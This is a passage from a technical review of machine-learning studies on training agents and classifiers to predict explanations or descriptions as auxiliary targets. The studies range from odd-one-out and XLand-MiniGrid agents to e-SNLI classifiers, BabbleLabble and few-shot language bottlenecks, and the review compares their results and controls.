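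The explanations in these experiments also named the relevant dimension, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The agent had to predict this sentence but never received it as an input, so it could not copy the answer from it. After one failed experiment, two dimensions were still possible, and the agent could at best give each some probability. After two failures with different dimensions, it could be certain if it remembered what it had tried and what had happened. Predicting the sentence well therefore required the same information as making the choice in the last trial.

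With four seeds per condition, agents trained with explanation targets succeeded in 96.9 per cent of cases on the easy levels and 90.5 per cent on the hard ones. Agents trained without these targets succeeded in 24.0 and 24.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

The task's reward structure helps explain the failure. An agent that guesses in the last trial gets the reward of 10 a quarter of the time, whatever it did before. Good experiments raise that rate only once the agent has also learned to interpret and remember their results. Until then, the large reward gives it almost no indication that experiments are useful.

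### Which explanations helped

Lampinen and colleagues ran controls, mostly in two dimensions, to find out why the explanations worked. The main two-dimensional comparison already counts against the idea that any additional target would help, because all the agents, with or without explanations, also learned to reconstruct the image they saw. An image contains far more information than a sentence, yet the reward-only agents still failed on shape and texture. When they removed the reconstruction target, the pattern of results stayed the same.

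Another control used sentences drawn at random from all those possible in any room. Agents that learned to predict these did no better than agents without text. The benefit therefore depends on the sentences being connected to the situation, much as in Caruana's experiments with shuffled extra outputs.

Mismatched sentences had a smaller effect when they fitted some object or possible choice in the current room but were unrelated to what the agent was doing. These sentences appeared at random on about 10 per cent of steps. In the basic task, agents trained on them reached a similar success rate, but much more slowly. In the wand experiments, such agents did not learn at all. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that explanations should respond to the agent's behaviour. This may well be right, but the control also made the targets noisier, because the agent could not predict which of the possible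 sentences would come next.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether another way of learning object properties would help the agent. They replaced half of the episodes with a simpler task, in which the agent received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. The agent did not learn the odd-one-out task noticeably faster, even when it had a separate policy network for each task. This is surprising, since property sentences alone were enough for learning in two dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better because they come in the situations where the features matter. The simpler task may also have helped less because an agent looking for something red can ignore shape and texture, whereas a property sentence covers all of an object's features.

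Explanations did not help when the agent only received them as inputs. When it received them and also had to predict them, it did worse than when it only had to predict them, presumably because it could copy each explanation without learning anything about the task. Lampinen and colleagues note that the agent could benefit from receiving each explanation one step after predicting it, but they did not test this.

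They also trained agents on only one kind of sentence, with two seeds for each condition.

| Task | Properties only | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional room | Learned, but more slowly than with both | Learned, but more slowly than with both |
| Three-dimensional room | About as good as both | Better than no text, but worse than properties |
| Wand, hard levels | No learning | Some learning, but less than with both |

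These differences fit the demands of each task. In three dimensions, the agent has to remember objects that are out of view, and predicting their properties encourages it to store the right features. In the wand experiments, it has to connect the result of an experiment with the relevant dimension, which only the reasons mention.

The timing also fits this account. The explanation loss dropped early in training, long before the agents mastered the task, and it dropped fastest for property sentences. So the agents could have first learned useful features from the text and then used them to choose. But this is weak evidence, because some of the early drop must come from fixed words such as "This is a", which an agent can learn to predict without looking at the objects.

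### Imitation instead of rewards

If explanations only made up for rare and uninformative rewards, they should matter less to an agent that can copy an expert. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this on the wand task in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They wrote a program that solves the task efficiently by trying colour, shape and texture in turn until it finds the relevant dimension, then sticking with it. The agent learned to predict the program's action at every step, so it never had to discover a useful experiment by itself.

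Explanation targets still made a large difference. Agents without them learned the task less readily and did worse on new cases. So the benefit is not limited to when rewards are rare. Even an agent given the correct action for every step apparently doesn't easily find the features that determine that action.

These experiments also tested generalisation more thoroughly. In one test, Lampinen and colleagues held back 20 per cent of the feature combinations during training. In another, at most two of the three dimensions had the difficult paired arrangement during training, and all three had it in the test. Agents with explanation targets did well on both. When colour, shape and texture always occurred together in training, the imitating agents also followed whichever feature their explanations had mentioned. This is not an independent replication, because the two studies share an environment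 and several authors, but it did use a different training method.

### Learning relations without text

Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents could learn most of their tasks without explanations, given enough data, especially with more elaborate techniques. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) provide good evidence for this in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They gave agents two simplified odd-one-out tasks in a flat scene, with rewards as the only feedback. In one, the agent had to find an object that was unique in either colour or shape.

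Their most successful agent combined a vision network, which had learned from unlabelled images to represent each object separately, with a Transformer that compared the objects. The agent solved both tasks about 98 per cent of the time, averaged over three seeds. The success rate fell to about 23 per cent when Yoon and colleagues replaced the Transformer with a simpler network. Agents that divided the image into fixed regions instead of objects also failed, even with a Transformer.

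The reward-only agents of Lampinen and colleagues received each image as a single list of numbers, which may have caused part of their difficulty. Explanation targets and a better vision system could both solve the same problem. But the tasks of Yoon and colleagues were easier, with no objects out of view and no hidden dimension to discover, so they are not evidence that better vision would be enough for the wand experiments.

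### Targets that are not sentences

Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that other kinds of targets could probably serve the same purpose as language if they highlight the same aspects of the task. Two earlier studies support this.

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which an agent dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable. Hidden rules that change from episode to episode determine each potion's effect and each stone's value. In a version without graphics, an agent trained on rewards scored 155 points on average. Using potions at random scored 146, and a program that made the best possible inferences about the rules scored 284. The agent's actions usually revealed enough to work out the rules, but it failed to use this information.

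Wang and colleagues then trained the agent to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present and which hidden rules were in force. These targets were numbers and categories, not sentences. In the version without graphics, the agent now scored close to the ideal program, although it received no additional information while playing. Predicting the counts helped more than predicting the hidden rules. This is weak evidence against the view that a target has to reveal the causal structure, since counting potions only requires an agent to represent what is in front of it. In the full three-dimensional game, the agent still needed information about the hidden rules as an input to get similar results.

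*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) used puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a grid of nine pictures with one missing, which the network has to choose from eight candidates. As an additional target, the network predicted 12 yes-or-no values indicating which relations, objects and attributes the puzzle involved. For example, if the shapes became steadily darker, the values for "progression", "shape" and "colour" would be yes.

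| Test puzzles | Without the extra target | With the extra target |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 62.6% | 76.9% |
| New pairs of familiar attributes | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Rules about the colour of shapes, absent from training | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Colours and sizes outside the training range | 17.2% | 15.5% |

Random guessing is right 12.5 per cent of the time. So the additional target helped the network learn the puzzles and recombine familiar parts, but it hardly helped with anything unfamiliar. The same may be true when the target is an explanation written as a sentence. In the odd-one-out experiments, even the tests with new combinations used colours, shapes and textures that the agents knew from training. These experiments do not show whether an agent that has learned to explain uniqueness in colour would recognise it in a feature that its explanations never mentioned.

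### How far the results reach

The most important limitation is that a program with access to the answer wrote the explanations. In the wand experiments, the sentence after the first trial already names the dimension that the agent is supposed to discover. An agent with explanation targets therefore receives much more relevant information during training than one that learns from rewards alone. The image reconstruction and random sentences are good controls for the amount of training signal and practice with text, but neither provides the same facts in another form. Lampinen and colleagues did not train an agent to predict the same features and relevant dimension as plain category labels, which would be necessary to separate the value of the facts from the value of the sentences.

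The program also used fixed templates, so the agents never encountered the varied wording and occasional mistakes of human explanations. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people could annotate recordings of an agent's behaviour, or that large pretrained models could describe the objects. But these models may fail to identify which features cause a reward, and they may work poorly in environments unlike their training data, such as Atari games.

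The agents also needed a large number of explanations because they started with no knowledge of language and learned it along with the task, from many repetitions of similar sentences. A person can often learn from a single explanation because they already understand the words. An agent that began with a trained language model might need fewer examples, but these experiments did not test that.

The small number of seeds is a minor problem for the main results, because the differences are many times larger than the variation between runs. It matters more for the controls with only two seeds, such as the property-matching task and the comparison of sentence types. A bigger concern is that all the tasks are variants of finding the odd one out. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the tasks cover several general difficulties, including relations, confounded features and experimentation, and expect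 the results to carry over to other settings. That is plausible, but in all of these tasks a short sentence can state exactly what makes a choice correct.

People do not understand many useful tasks well enough to explain them. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of predicting the structure of proteins. Some domains may be irreducibly complex, and forcing a system to follow simple explanations there could make it worse. They think their method is less risky than stricter ones because the agent does not have to use its explanations when it acts. But the explanations can still strongly influence what the agent does. In the experiment with confounded features, explanations about shape raised the share of choices by shape from 24.2 to 87.5 per cent, even though the rewards did not favour shape.

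## Agents trained to describe their situation instead of explaining a choice

In the simpler odd-one-out rooms, agents learned the task even when their only text was a list of an object's properties. Such a list gives no reason for any choice, so perhaps the text only needs to be informative. Nasir and colleagues extended this idea with STRAT (State-Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task), which trains an agent to describe its own situation at every step.

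### A form with 24 blanks

Their agents play XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of computer-generated puzzles on a nine-by-nine grid. An agent's input includes a five-by-five area in front of it and the direction it is facing, but not the puzzle's goal or rules. The goal might be to stand next to a purple square, and the rules turn objects into other objects when they touch. The agent has 243 steps and receives one reward at the end if it succeeds.

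The text has 90 tokens, of which 66 never change. The other 24 are slots for the agent's position and direction, the goal, the current subgoal, the last action and whether it helped, and the object the agent is carrying. A completed template could include "I am at position 3 5 facing east. The goal is near purple square." The simulator supplies the position, the goal and the inventory, and a program finds the subgoals by working backwards from the goal through the rules. The agent's own value function determines whether the last action helped. If the expected reward went up, the action counts as having brought the agent "closer".

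STRAT adds the text loss, averaged over all 90 positions, to the usual reinforcement-learning loss with a weight λ of 1. The network soon learns the 66 fixed tokens, which then add almost nothing to the loss. The average loss over the 24 varying tokens therefore has an effective weight of about 24/90, or 0.27.

The network predicts all 90 tokens at once from the same features, and no token depends on the ones before it, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' agents generated sentences word by word. STRAT's text is more like a form with 24 blanks, each a separate classification problem.

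### Results on 60 puzzles

Nasir and colleagues compared STRAT with the same agent trained without the text loss. They used 15 puzzles from each of four families and trained every agent with 10 seeds.

| Family | What the agent has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | Reach or hold an object that is already there | Both agents succeed |
| Go-hold | Create an object by walking and carrying, then reach or hold it | STRAT is better on all 15 puzzles |
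| Beside | Create an object and put it next to another | STRAT is better on 40 per cent, and neither agent solves the rest |
| Align | Line up two objects to create a third on the way to the goal | Both agents fail |

As in the odd-one-out experiments, the text made no difference where reward alone was enough. It also did not prevent failure on the Align puzzles, which Nasir and colleagues attribute to the lack of any reward for lining up objects. The text could not make up for this because the subgoal slot changes only after the agent completes a step, so an agent that never lines up two objects by chance never gets to predict the next subgoal.

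To find out which parts of the text mattered, they trained agents on shorter versions. They describe the results for two Go-hold puzzles.

| Text the agent predicts | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Failure |
| Goal and subgoal | Little or no learning, with an average return of about 0.1 |
| Everything except position | Clearly worse than the full text |
| Everything except the last action | Good |
| Position and last action | Good |
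| Everything | Good, but a lower average than the two other good versions on one puzzle |

Predicting the goal and subgoal may have taught a struggling agent little, even though they seem to be exactly what an agent needs to know. If each agent trained on a single puzzle, as the separate learning curves suggest, its goal never changed, and it could predict the goal slot without looking at anything. The subgoal slot would also stay the same until the agent completed the first step.

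The position, however, changes whenever the agent moves and is not among the agent's inputs. To predict it, the agent has to remember the walls it has seen and keep track of its own moves. This kind of memory also helps the agent find an object again.

Nasir and colleagues relate the parts of the text to a theory of how people find their way and conclude that an agent needs every part. Their results don't support this, since position and last action alone did at least as well as the full text. They also used only two puzzles, so it is unclear whether position would matter as much elsewhere.

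### Changes inside the network

Nasir and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the features that the policy and the text output share. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary, so it is 1 if they all rise and fall together, however many there are. It collapsed during training in the reward-only agents but not in those trained with STRAT.

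This fits the idea that a rare reward does little to train a network to represent its surroundings. However, Nasir and colleagues note that rank also rises when an agent learns to complete its task, so the higher rank may be partly a result of STRAT's success rather than its cause.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that test whether a particular fact can be read from a network's features. The less data a probe needs, the more readily available the fact is. As expected, probes could find the position and the inventory, which the agents had learned to predict. The features also showed whether the target object was in view, which is not in the template. The features of the reward-only agents did not show this, nor did those of agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal.

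Agents trained on everything except position also encoded whether the target was in view, but they still performed poorly, so encoding this fact was not enough to solve the puzzles.

### The notation of the text

STRAT's agents started without any knowledge of language, so words were arbitrary symbols to them. A pretrained language model, however, already handles some forms of text better than others. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this matters in chess, using two notations for the same board. ASCII is a diagram with a letter for each piece and a dot for each empty square. FEN is more compact because it replaces each run of empty squares with a number. If the right-hand knight leaves a row written as "2N2N2", the row becomes "2N5", so the model has to add up empty squares. In ASCII, it only has to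 replace a letter with a dot.

The models learned mainly to find the best chess move, but also to predict the board after a given move and to name a legal move. These auxiliary tasks raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at finding the best move from 20.6 to 22.6 per cent with boards in ASCII and from 19.9 to 22.3 per cent with boards in FEN. The gains are small, but tripling the number of best-move examples raised ASCII accuracy only to 22.2 per cent. Auxiliary tasks about the contents of the board, such as counting pieces, gave smaller and less consistent gains. The content of the auxiliary text therefore mattered, even though none of it explained why a move was good.

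In those tests, the main and auxiliary tasks used the same notation. Kim and colleagues varied the combination of notations in another experiment, in which they trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write commentary on chess moves. Some versions of the model had first trained on best moves and the auxiliary tasks. The table gives the percentage of factual claims in the commentary that were correct.

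| Notation of the earlier training | Commentary in FEN | Commentary in ASCII |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 33.7 | 44.0 |
| FEN | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| ASCII | 44.0 | 51.0 |

Earlier training helped most when the notations matched. ASCII training also helped with commentary in FEN, but FEN training did not help with commentary in ASCII. The test used only 50 positions, so the drop from 44.0 to 41.7 may be due to chance. The earlier training also included the best-move task, so the auxiliary tasks may not account for all of the improvement.

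A mismatch between the training and test formats was more obviously harmful in the best-move task. When Olmo3-7B, another language model, was trained in FEN and tested in ASCII, adding the auxiliary tasks lowered its accuracy from 15.2 to 7.7 per cent.

The notation also determined whether longer reasoning helped. To predict the next board, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as in explain-before training. Kim and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter model on either short (about 260 tokens) or long (about 650 tokens) versions of this reasoning. The longer version raised accuracy from 53.9 to 61.3 per cent in FEN but lowered it from 93.4 to 71.3 per cent in ASCII. Perhaps going through the board row by row helps with a difficult notation but mainly adds opportunities for copying errors in an easy one.

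Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, compared training on descriptions with training on explanations in the same environments, using tasks such as navigating websites. The language models first tried actions that differed from an expert's. One group then learned to predict what happened next, such as the error message after entering an invalid date. Another group learned from explanations that the models wrote themselves, comparing their own actions with the expert's. In all eight environments, both groups did better than models that only imitated the expert. So learning to describe consequences can be enough to improve on imitation here too, although both groups had information about failed actions that the imitators lacked.

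### A null result with a lookup table

*Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations* (Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues, 2020) found no clear benefit from explanations in a two-player arithmetic board game. The learner played against a program that looked three moves ahead. After choosing a move, the program selected up to three alternatives and told the learner how much more or less reward each would have brought. The learner received only these numbers, not a sentence such as "I did this because the other move would have earned me two fewer points".

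Tulli and colleagues expected such explanations to speed up learning, especially when combined with demonstrations of good moves. They gave every learner 100,000 examples in total and repeated the training 100 times for each condition. Learners with explanations needed slightly fewer examples to win most of their games, but adding demonstrations brought no further improvement. The researchers concluded that the data did not confirm their hypothesis.

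Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed because they were unrelated to the task's abstract structure. This is plausible because a difference in reward does not show the learner which feature of a position made a move bad.

A more basic reason may be that the learner stored a separate value for every combination of position and move in a table. An explanation changed only the entries for the moves it mentioned. The learner had no shared representation for explanations to improve, and it did not have to predict them. The result is therefore weak evidence against explanations as auxiliary targets.

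### Language or hidden information

STRAT's agents learned from facts that the reward-only agents never received, such as their exact position and the next subgoal. As in the odd-one-out experiments, the gains may come from this information rather than from the sentences.

As in *Alchemy*, targets without words can produce large gains. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on a counting game in which a string of zeros and ones forms a binary number. The agent chooses about half of the digits, chance determines the rest, and the agent earns a reward if the final number is divisible by k. To play well, it has to track the remainder so far. Allchin trained some agents to predict this remainder as a plain category, which made almost no difference for k = 2 and k = 3 but raised the success rate for k = 11 from 46 to 89 per cent of the best achievable. STRAT showed a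 similar pattern, with no gain on easy tasks and a large one where reward alone fails.

The agent had seen every digit and could in principle have calculated the remainder, so it was not strictly hidden. Most useful targets can probably be worked out from the agent's experience in this way. If nothing in that experience indicates a fact, the agent can only learn how common each answer is. STRAT's position slot is useful because the agent can work out its position from what it has seen and done, even though its current view does not show it.

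*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) is the closest existing test of whether words have an effect beyond the information they carry. Its agents uncovered tiles on a four-by-four board to find a pattern of red squares while avoiding white ones. During training, they also predicted the complete hidden board in one of several forms. Some predicted the colours of the 16 tiles directly. Others predicted a numerical encoding of a text, either a person's description (such as "U shape") or a template listing the row and column of every red tile.

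Agents trained to predict the tile colours did substantially better than reward-only agents on patterns that people had created. The template text had a similar effect, so putting the same facts into words added little. Descriptions by people gave the best results on these patterns, but agents trained on those descriptions did worse than reward-only agents on computer-generated patterns with similar statistics.

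The advantage of the human descriptions seems to come from abstract concepts such as lines and shapes. Kumar and colleagues obtained a similar preference for human patterns without language, using encodings of short drawing programs with reusable parts. This suggests that the concepts a target captures matter more than whether it is written in words.

There is also evidence that training agents to describe their situation can help even when the descriptions contain no hidden facts. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents to hunt prey on a grid and to describe where they saw it, in words such as "North" or "South East". A program derived these descriptions from the agents' own observations, so they contained nothing the agents could not see. Even when agents could not send each other messages, those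 trained on the descriptions did better than those trained without them.

The descriptions still contained one kind of outside knowledge, because their designers knew that the prey's position mattered and left out almost everything else. A text can therefore help by supplying facts missing from the agent's view, selecting the relevant facts from what the agent already sees, or putting those facts into a useful form.

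An experiment to separate these effects would need five groups of otherwise identical agents:

| Group | Auxiliary target |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Sentences that include facts from the simulator |
| 3 | The same facts as category labels |
| 4 | Sentences about relevant facts in the agent's current view |
| 5 | The facts from group 4 as category labels |

If group 2 did better than group 3, that would show that the form of a sentence matters. If they did equally well but both beat groups 4 and 5, the benefit would come from the hidden facts. If group 5 did better than group 1, that would show that selecting relevant facts helps. For a fair comparison, all groups would have to receive their targets at the same moments, and the researchers would have to tune λ separately for each group. With pretrained language models, they could add a group whose sentences replace each real word with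 a made-up code word, to test whether the models' existing knowledge of language contributes.

STRAT would be an easy place to start, because its 24 slots are almost category labels already. Removing the 66 fixed tokens and adjusting λ to match would probably change very little.

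## Classifiers trained on explanations and descriptions written by people

Programs generated most of the texts in the simulated worlds. Camburu and colleagues ran an early large test of whether explanations written by people improve a classifier, and found no gain in accuracy.

### Collecting the explanations

The sentence pairs came from SNLI, an existing collection of about 570,000 labeled pairs. To create e-SNLI, 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw pairs with their correct labels and explained the labels. They wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair.

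Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label. For a contradiction, they had to highlight words in both sentences, but for a neutral pair they could highlight words only in the second. They then wrote a sentence explaining the label, which had to contain at least half of the highlighted words as well as some others. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" rather than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

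Some workers saved effort by inserting both sentences into a template such as "Just because … doesn't mean …". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates and collected new explanations to replace the 11 per cent that closely matched one. They then graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of 9.6 per cent. The rate was highest for entailment, at 19.6 per cent, partly because workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

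### No gain in accuracy

Camburu and colleagues added their explanation decoder to InferSent, a classifier that encodes each sentence separately with a recurrent network. InferSent combines the two encodings, their difference and their product into one list of features and uses it to predict the label. The researchers set the label weight α to 0.6.

Over five seeds, the network trained with explanations averaged 83.96 per cent on the test set, and the one trained only on labels averaged 84.01 per cent. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.25 points in both cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of explanations is therefore about −0.4 to +0.3 points, which is consistent with a tiny gain but not with one of a full point.

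The network also explained its labels poorly. Among the first 100 test pairs, only 35 per cent of its explanations were correct when the label was right. Giving the explanation loss more weight did not improve label accuracy, though the network may still have learned too little from the explanations for them to affect its labels. Their language bottleneck, whose decoder was trained only on explanations, wrote correct explanations in up to 64 per cent of cases but labelled only 81.7 per cent of the test pairs correctly.

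They also tested the networks, without further training, on two collections of sentence pairs from other sources.

| Test set | Labels only | Labels and explanations | Labels and copies of the input sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK-E | 53.3% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| MultiNLI | 57.0% | 57.2% | 55.4% |

The gains from explanations are smaller than the variation between seeds. On MultiNLI, which covers many more kinds of text, fewer than 2 per cent of the explanations were correct when the classifier predicted the right label.

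The results were better when Camburu and colleagues reused the sentence encoders for ten other tasks, such as judging film reviews and rating how similar two sentences are. They kept each encoder fixed and trained simple classifiers on its output. Compared with the label-only encoder, the encoder trained with explanations was significantly better on four tasks and significantly worse on one. The encoder trained to reproduce its input sentences was worse on six and better on two, so practice in generating text does not account for the gains.

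Still, the gains were small. Accuracy at recognising positive and negative opinions rose from 88.5 to 88.8 per cent, and the largest gain, in correlation with human similarity ratings, was from 0.65 to 0.68. The explanations apparently changed the shared representation slightly without affecting performance on the task they explained.

### A larger, pretrained model

By 2020, researchers could start from models already trained on large amounts of text. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used one of these, T5, which handles every task by turning one text into another. With explain-after training, the model learned to return a label and then an explanation when the word "explain" came before the input, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible" for a film review. Without that word, it returned only the label.

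The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, labelled 92.3 per cent of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly. The previous record, 91.6 per cent, was for a different model. Narang and colleagues did not report the accuracy of T5 trained on the same labels without explanations, so the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped.

They did have a T5 model of the same size trained without explanations for MultiRC, a reading test in which the explanations are passages copied from the text. Its F1 score was 87.6, slightly higher than the 86.6 of the model trained with explanations. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

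In another experiment, which comes closer to a controlled comparison, they kept all the e-SNLI labels but removed most of the explanations from the training data. Accuracy stayed roughly constant even when only 100 of about 549,000 explanations remained. If the explanations had contributed much to the record, removing more than 99.9 per cent of them should have lowered accuracy.

The result was the same on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but its explanations are a poor test of the method. For one question with the answer "cooties", the explanation was "american horror comedy film directed". Human raters thought only 16 per cent of CoS-E's explanations supported the answer, compared with 78 per cent of e-SNLI's.

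### Retrieving explanations instead of predicting them

Hase and Bansal reviewed four studies that used free-text explanations as training targets, including the two on e-SNLI, and noted that none improved performance. They found it surprising, and possibly concerning, that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without this affecting how well it did the task.

They built a system that searches the training explanations for ones relevant to a new case and adds them to the input. Nobody has to explain the new case, so the explanations cannot give away its label the way e-SNLI explanations do. The researchers did not run their own test of explanations as targets.

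To control what the explanations contained, Hase and Bansal invented a task with strings of 20 numbers. A string might look like this:

962 1 80 27 34 80 17 40 27 99 27 50 80 67 27 17 53 40 8 71

The first number, 962, is the index of the relevant explanation, here (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The second number indicates which pair in the explanation to compare. Because it is 1, the classifier has to compare the counts of 80s and 40s. There are three 80s and two 40s, so the label is 1. If the second number were 2, the classifier would compare the 17s and 27s instead, and the label would be 0 because there are two 17s and four 27s.

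The training set had 5,000 strings with 500 different index numbers. A classifier trained only on strings and labels has to infer which numbers matter for each index from ten examples. If it can look up the explanations, it only has to learn once how to use them.

| Training | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| 5,000 strings, no explanations | about 62% |
| 50,000 strings, no explanations | 87% |
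| 5,000 strings, with retrieved explanations | over 98% |

All three classifiers used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. Random guessing would be right half the time. On this task, adding explanations improved accuracy more than using ten times as many labels did.

The success depended on some convenient properties of the task. Without the index number in the string, the system could no longer learn to find the right explanations, and its accuracy fell from 98.6 to 54.7 per cent. When the explanations were shortened to the two numbers it had to compare, it reached only about 75 per cent, apparently because it could not infer what these extra numbers were for. When both pairs always gave the same label in training, even complete explanations did not lead it to use the right pair. The odd-one-out agents did follow the explained feature in a similar situation, but they had learned to predict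 the explanations and gained nothing from receiving them only as inputs.

Hase and Bansal then tried retrieval on three real datasets. Two of them, SemEval and TACRED, contain sentences in which a classifier has to identify the relation between two people or things, such as marriage.

| Dataset | Training examples | Explanations | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
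| e-SNLI, small sample | 5,000 | 5,000 | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| e-SNLI, all | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.3% | 88.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. More labels did help. For example, doubling the number of TACRED training examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points without any explanations.

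Hase and Bansal suspect that the real datasets lack at least one of the properties that made retrieval work on the number strings. First, an explanation has to be relevant to other cases. Ten training strings shared each explanation in the artificial task, but "Not all babies are blonde" is of little use for a sentence pair about firefighters. Second, the explanation has to contain something the model could not easily infer from the input.

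### Turning explanations into labelling rules

The annotators of SemEval and TACRED wrote explanations that were almost rules. One annotator justified the label "spouse" by the phrase "'s husband" between two names at most five words apart. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) had already found that turning such explanations into programs that could label new sentences made a large difference.

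BabbleLabble converts annotators' written explanations into small programs that label data. Suppose the task is to decide whether a news sentence implies that two people are married. An annotator reads a sentence about a woman and her late husband, labels it as true and writes "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." A parser with fixed grammar rules turns this explanation into a program that labels any sentence with this pattern as true and abstains on all others.

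The parser usually produces several programs from each explanation, and most of them are wrong. Filters therefore remove every program that mislabels the annotator's own example, gives all sentences the same label or duplicates another program. For the marriage task, the parser produced 156 programs from 30 explanations, and 10 per cent of them were correct. The filters kept 19, of which 84 per cent were correct.

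BabbleLabble then runs the remaining programs on thousands of unlabelled sentences. Where their labels conflict, it gives more weight to the programs whose labels usually match those of others. This produces a large training set with imperfect labels, which BabbleLabble uses to train an ordinary classifier. The classifier can pick up patterns that appear in none of the explanations. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, for example, it learned to rely on the words "could produce a".

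The table compares classifiers trained from 30 explanations with classifiers trained on individual labels.

| Task | F1 score from 30 explanations | F1 scores from labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 41.8 from 3,000 labels, 55.0 from 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 41.9 from 1,000 labels, 44.5 from 3,000 |
| Kinases that affect proteins | 47.3 | 46.8 from 150 labels, 51.0 from 300 |

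Hancock and colleagues describe this as training classifiers 5 to 100 times faster. That range compares the number of explanations with the number of labels, but writing 30 explanations took as long as assigning 60 labels, so annotators still worked roughly 2.5 to 50 times faster.

The comparison favours explanations in one respect, because only BabbleLabble used the unlabelled sentences, about 5,500 to 22,000 per task. When Hancock and colleagues instead gave the programs' outputs to a classifier as additional features, the average F1 was 37.1 rather than 46.6. The annotators also knew which expressions the parser could handle. For the disease task, the explanations were English translations of labelling programs from an earlier project, so they may have been better than those an annotator would normally write.

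Even so, these explanations contained information that a classifier could use. Auxiliary targets use much less of that information than rules do. A rule based on "her husband" labels every sentence in which the phrase occurs near the second name. As a target, the same explanation only trains the network to reproduce one sentence for one example, and the network may not learn the rule from that.

### Making decisions through a description

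Researchers have compared a language bottleneck with an auxiliary target on the same few-shot learning tasks, in which a system must learn a new concept from a handful of examples. *Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) used pictures of coloured shapes generated by ShapeWorld. The system is given four pictures that illustrate a concept, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and has to decide whether a fifth picture fits.

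Descriptions were available for the 9,000 concepts in the training set but not for the test concepts. The method uses them as follows:

1. One network learns to judge whether a picture matches a description.
2. Another network learns to write a description from four pictures of the same concept.
3. For a new concept, the second network writes ten candidate descriptions.
4. The first network checks each candidate against the four pictures and keeps the one that fits best.
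5. The first network then uses this description to judge the fifth picture.

This is a language bottleneck because the four example pictures affect the final decision only through the description.

Andreas and colleagues also tested the method on editing text. They gave the system five words that a hidden rule had changed, and it had to apply the same rule to a sixth. Crowd workers described the rules in their own words, whereas a program had written the descriptions of the shapes.

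| Method | Shapes | Text editing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from examples without language | 64% | 62% |
| Same, with descriptions as an auxiliary target | 64% | 59% |
| Language bottleneck | 70% | 76% |

Descriptions helped when the model made decisions through them, but not when it only predicted them as an auxiliary target. On the editing task, predicting them did speed up training, although the final accuracy was slightly lower.

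But better features were only part of the bottleneck's advantage. In the editing task, the system generated 100 descriptions and chose the one that best explained the five examples. Its accuracy on validation data was 80 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when it generated just one description, which was no better than without language. Much of the gain came from searching through many possible rules at test time, which a system with an auxiliary target does not do. The system's own descriptions also led to higher accuracy than those of the crowd workers, which gave 75 per cent and included responses like "I have no idea".

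### Predicting the description only in training

The auxiliary target of Andreas and colleagues also had a flaw. Their system used one network to encode the four example pictures and another for the picture it had to judge, and only the first learned to predict descriptions. The method depends on a shared representation, which the two networks did not have. *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (Mu, Liang and Goodman, 2019) reports that the second network overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training data that did not carry over to new pictures.

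Mu and colleagues used a single encoder to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then averaged the lists for the examples of each class. A new picture gets the label of the class whose average is most similar to its own list. During training, a decoder also had to produce each class's description from its average. The weight λ of the description loss was 20 for the shapes and 5 for a second dataset, of bird photographs. The researchers discarded the decoder after training, which makes this method a strict form of separate-output training.

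The bird photographs were a more realistic test, with text written by people. The encoder trained on 100 species. In testing, it received one photograph of each of five new species and had to match other photographs to them, so a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. Crowd workers had described individual photographs without mentioning the species, and Mu and colleagues pooled 20 descriptions per species. Some descriptions mention details that apply only to the individual bird pictured, so the targets were noisy.

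| Method | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| Language bottleneck | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| Description as an auxiliary target | 67.3% | 61.2% |

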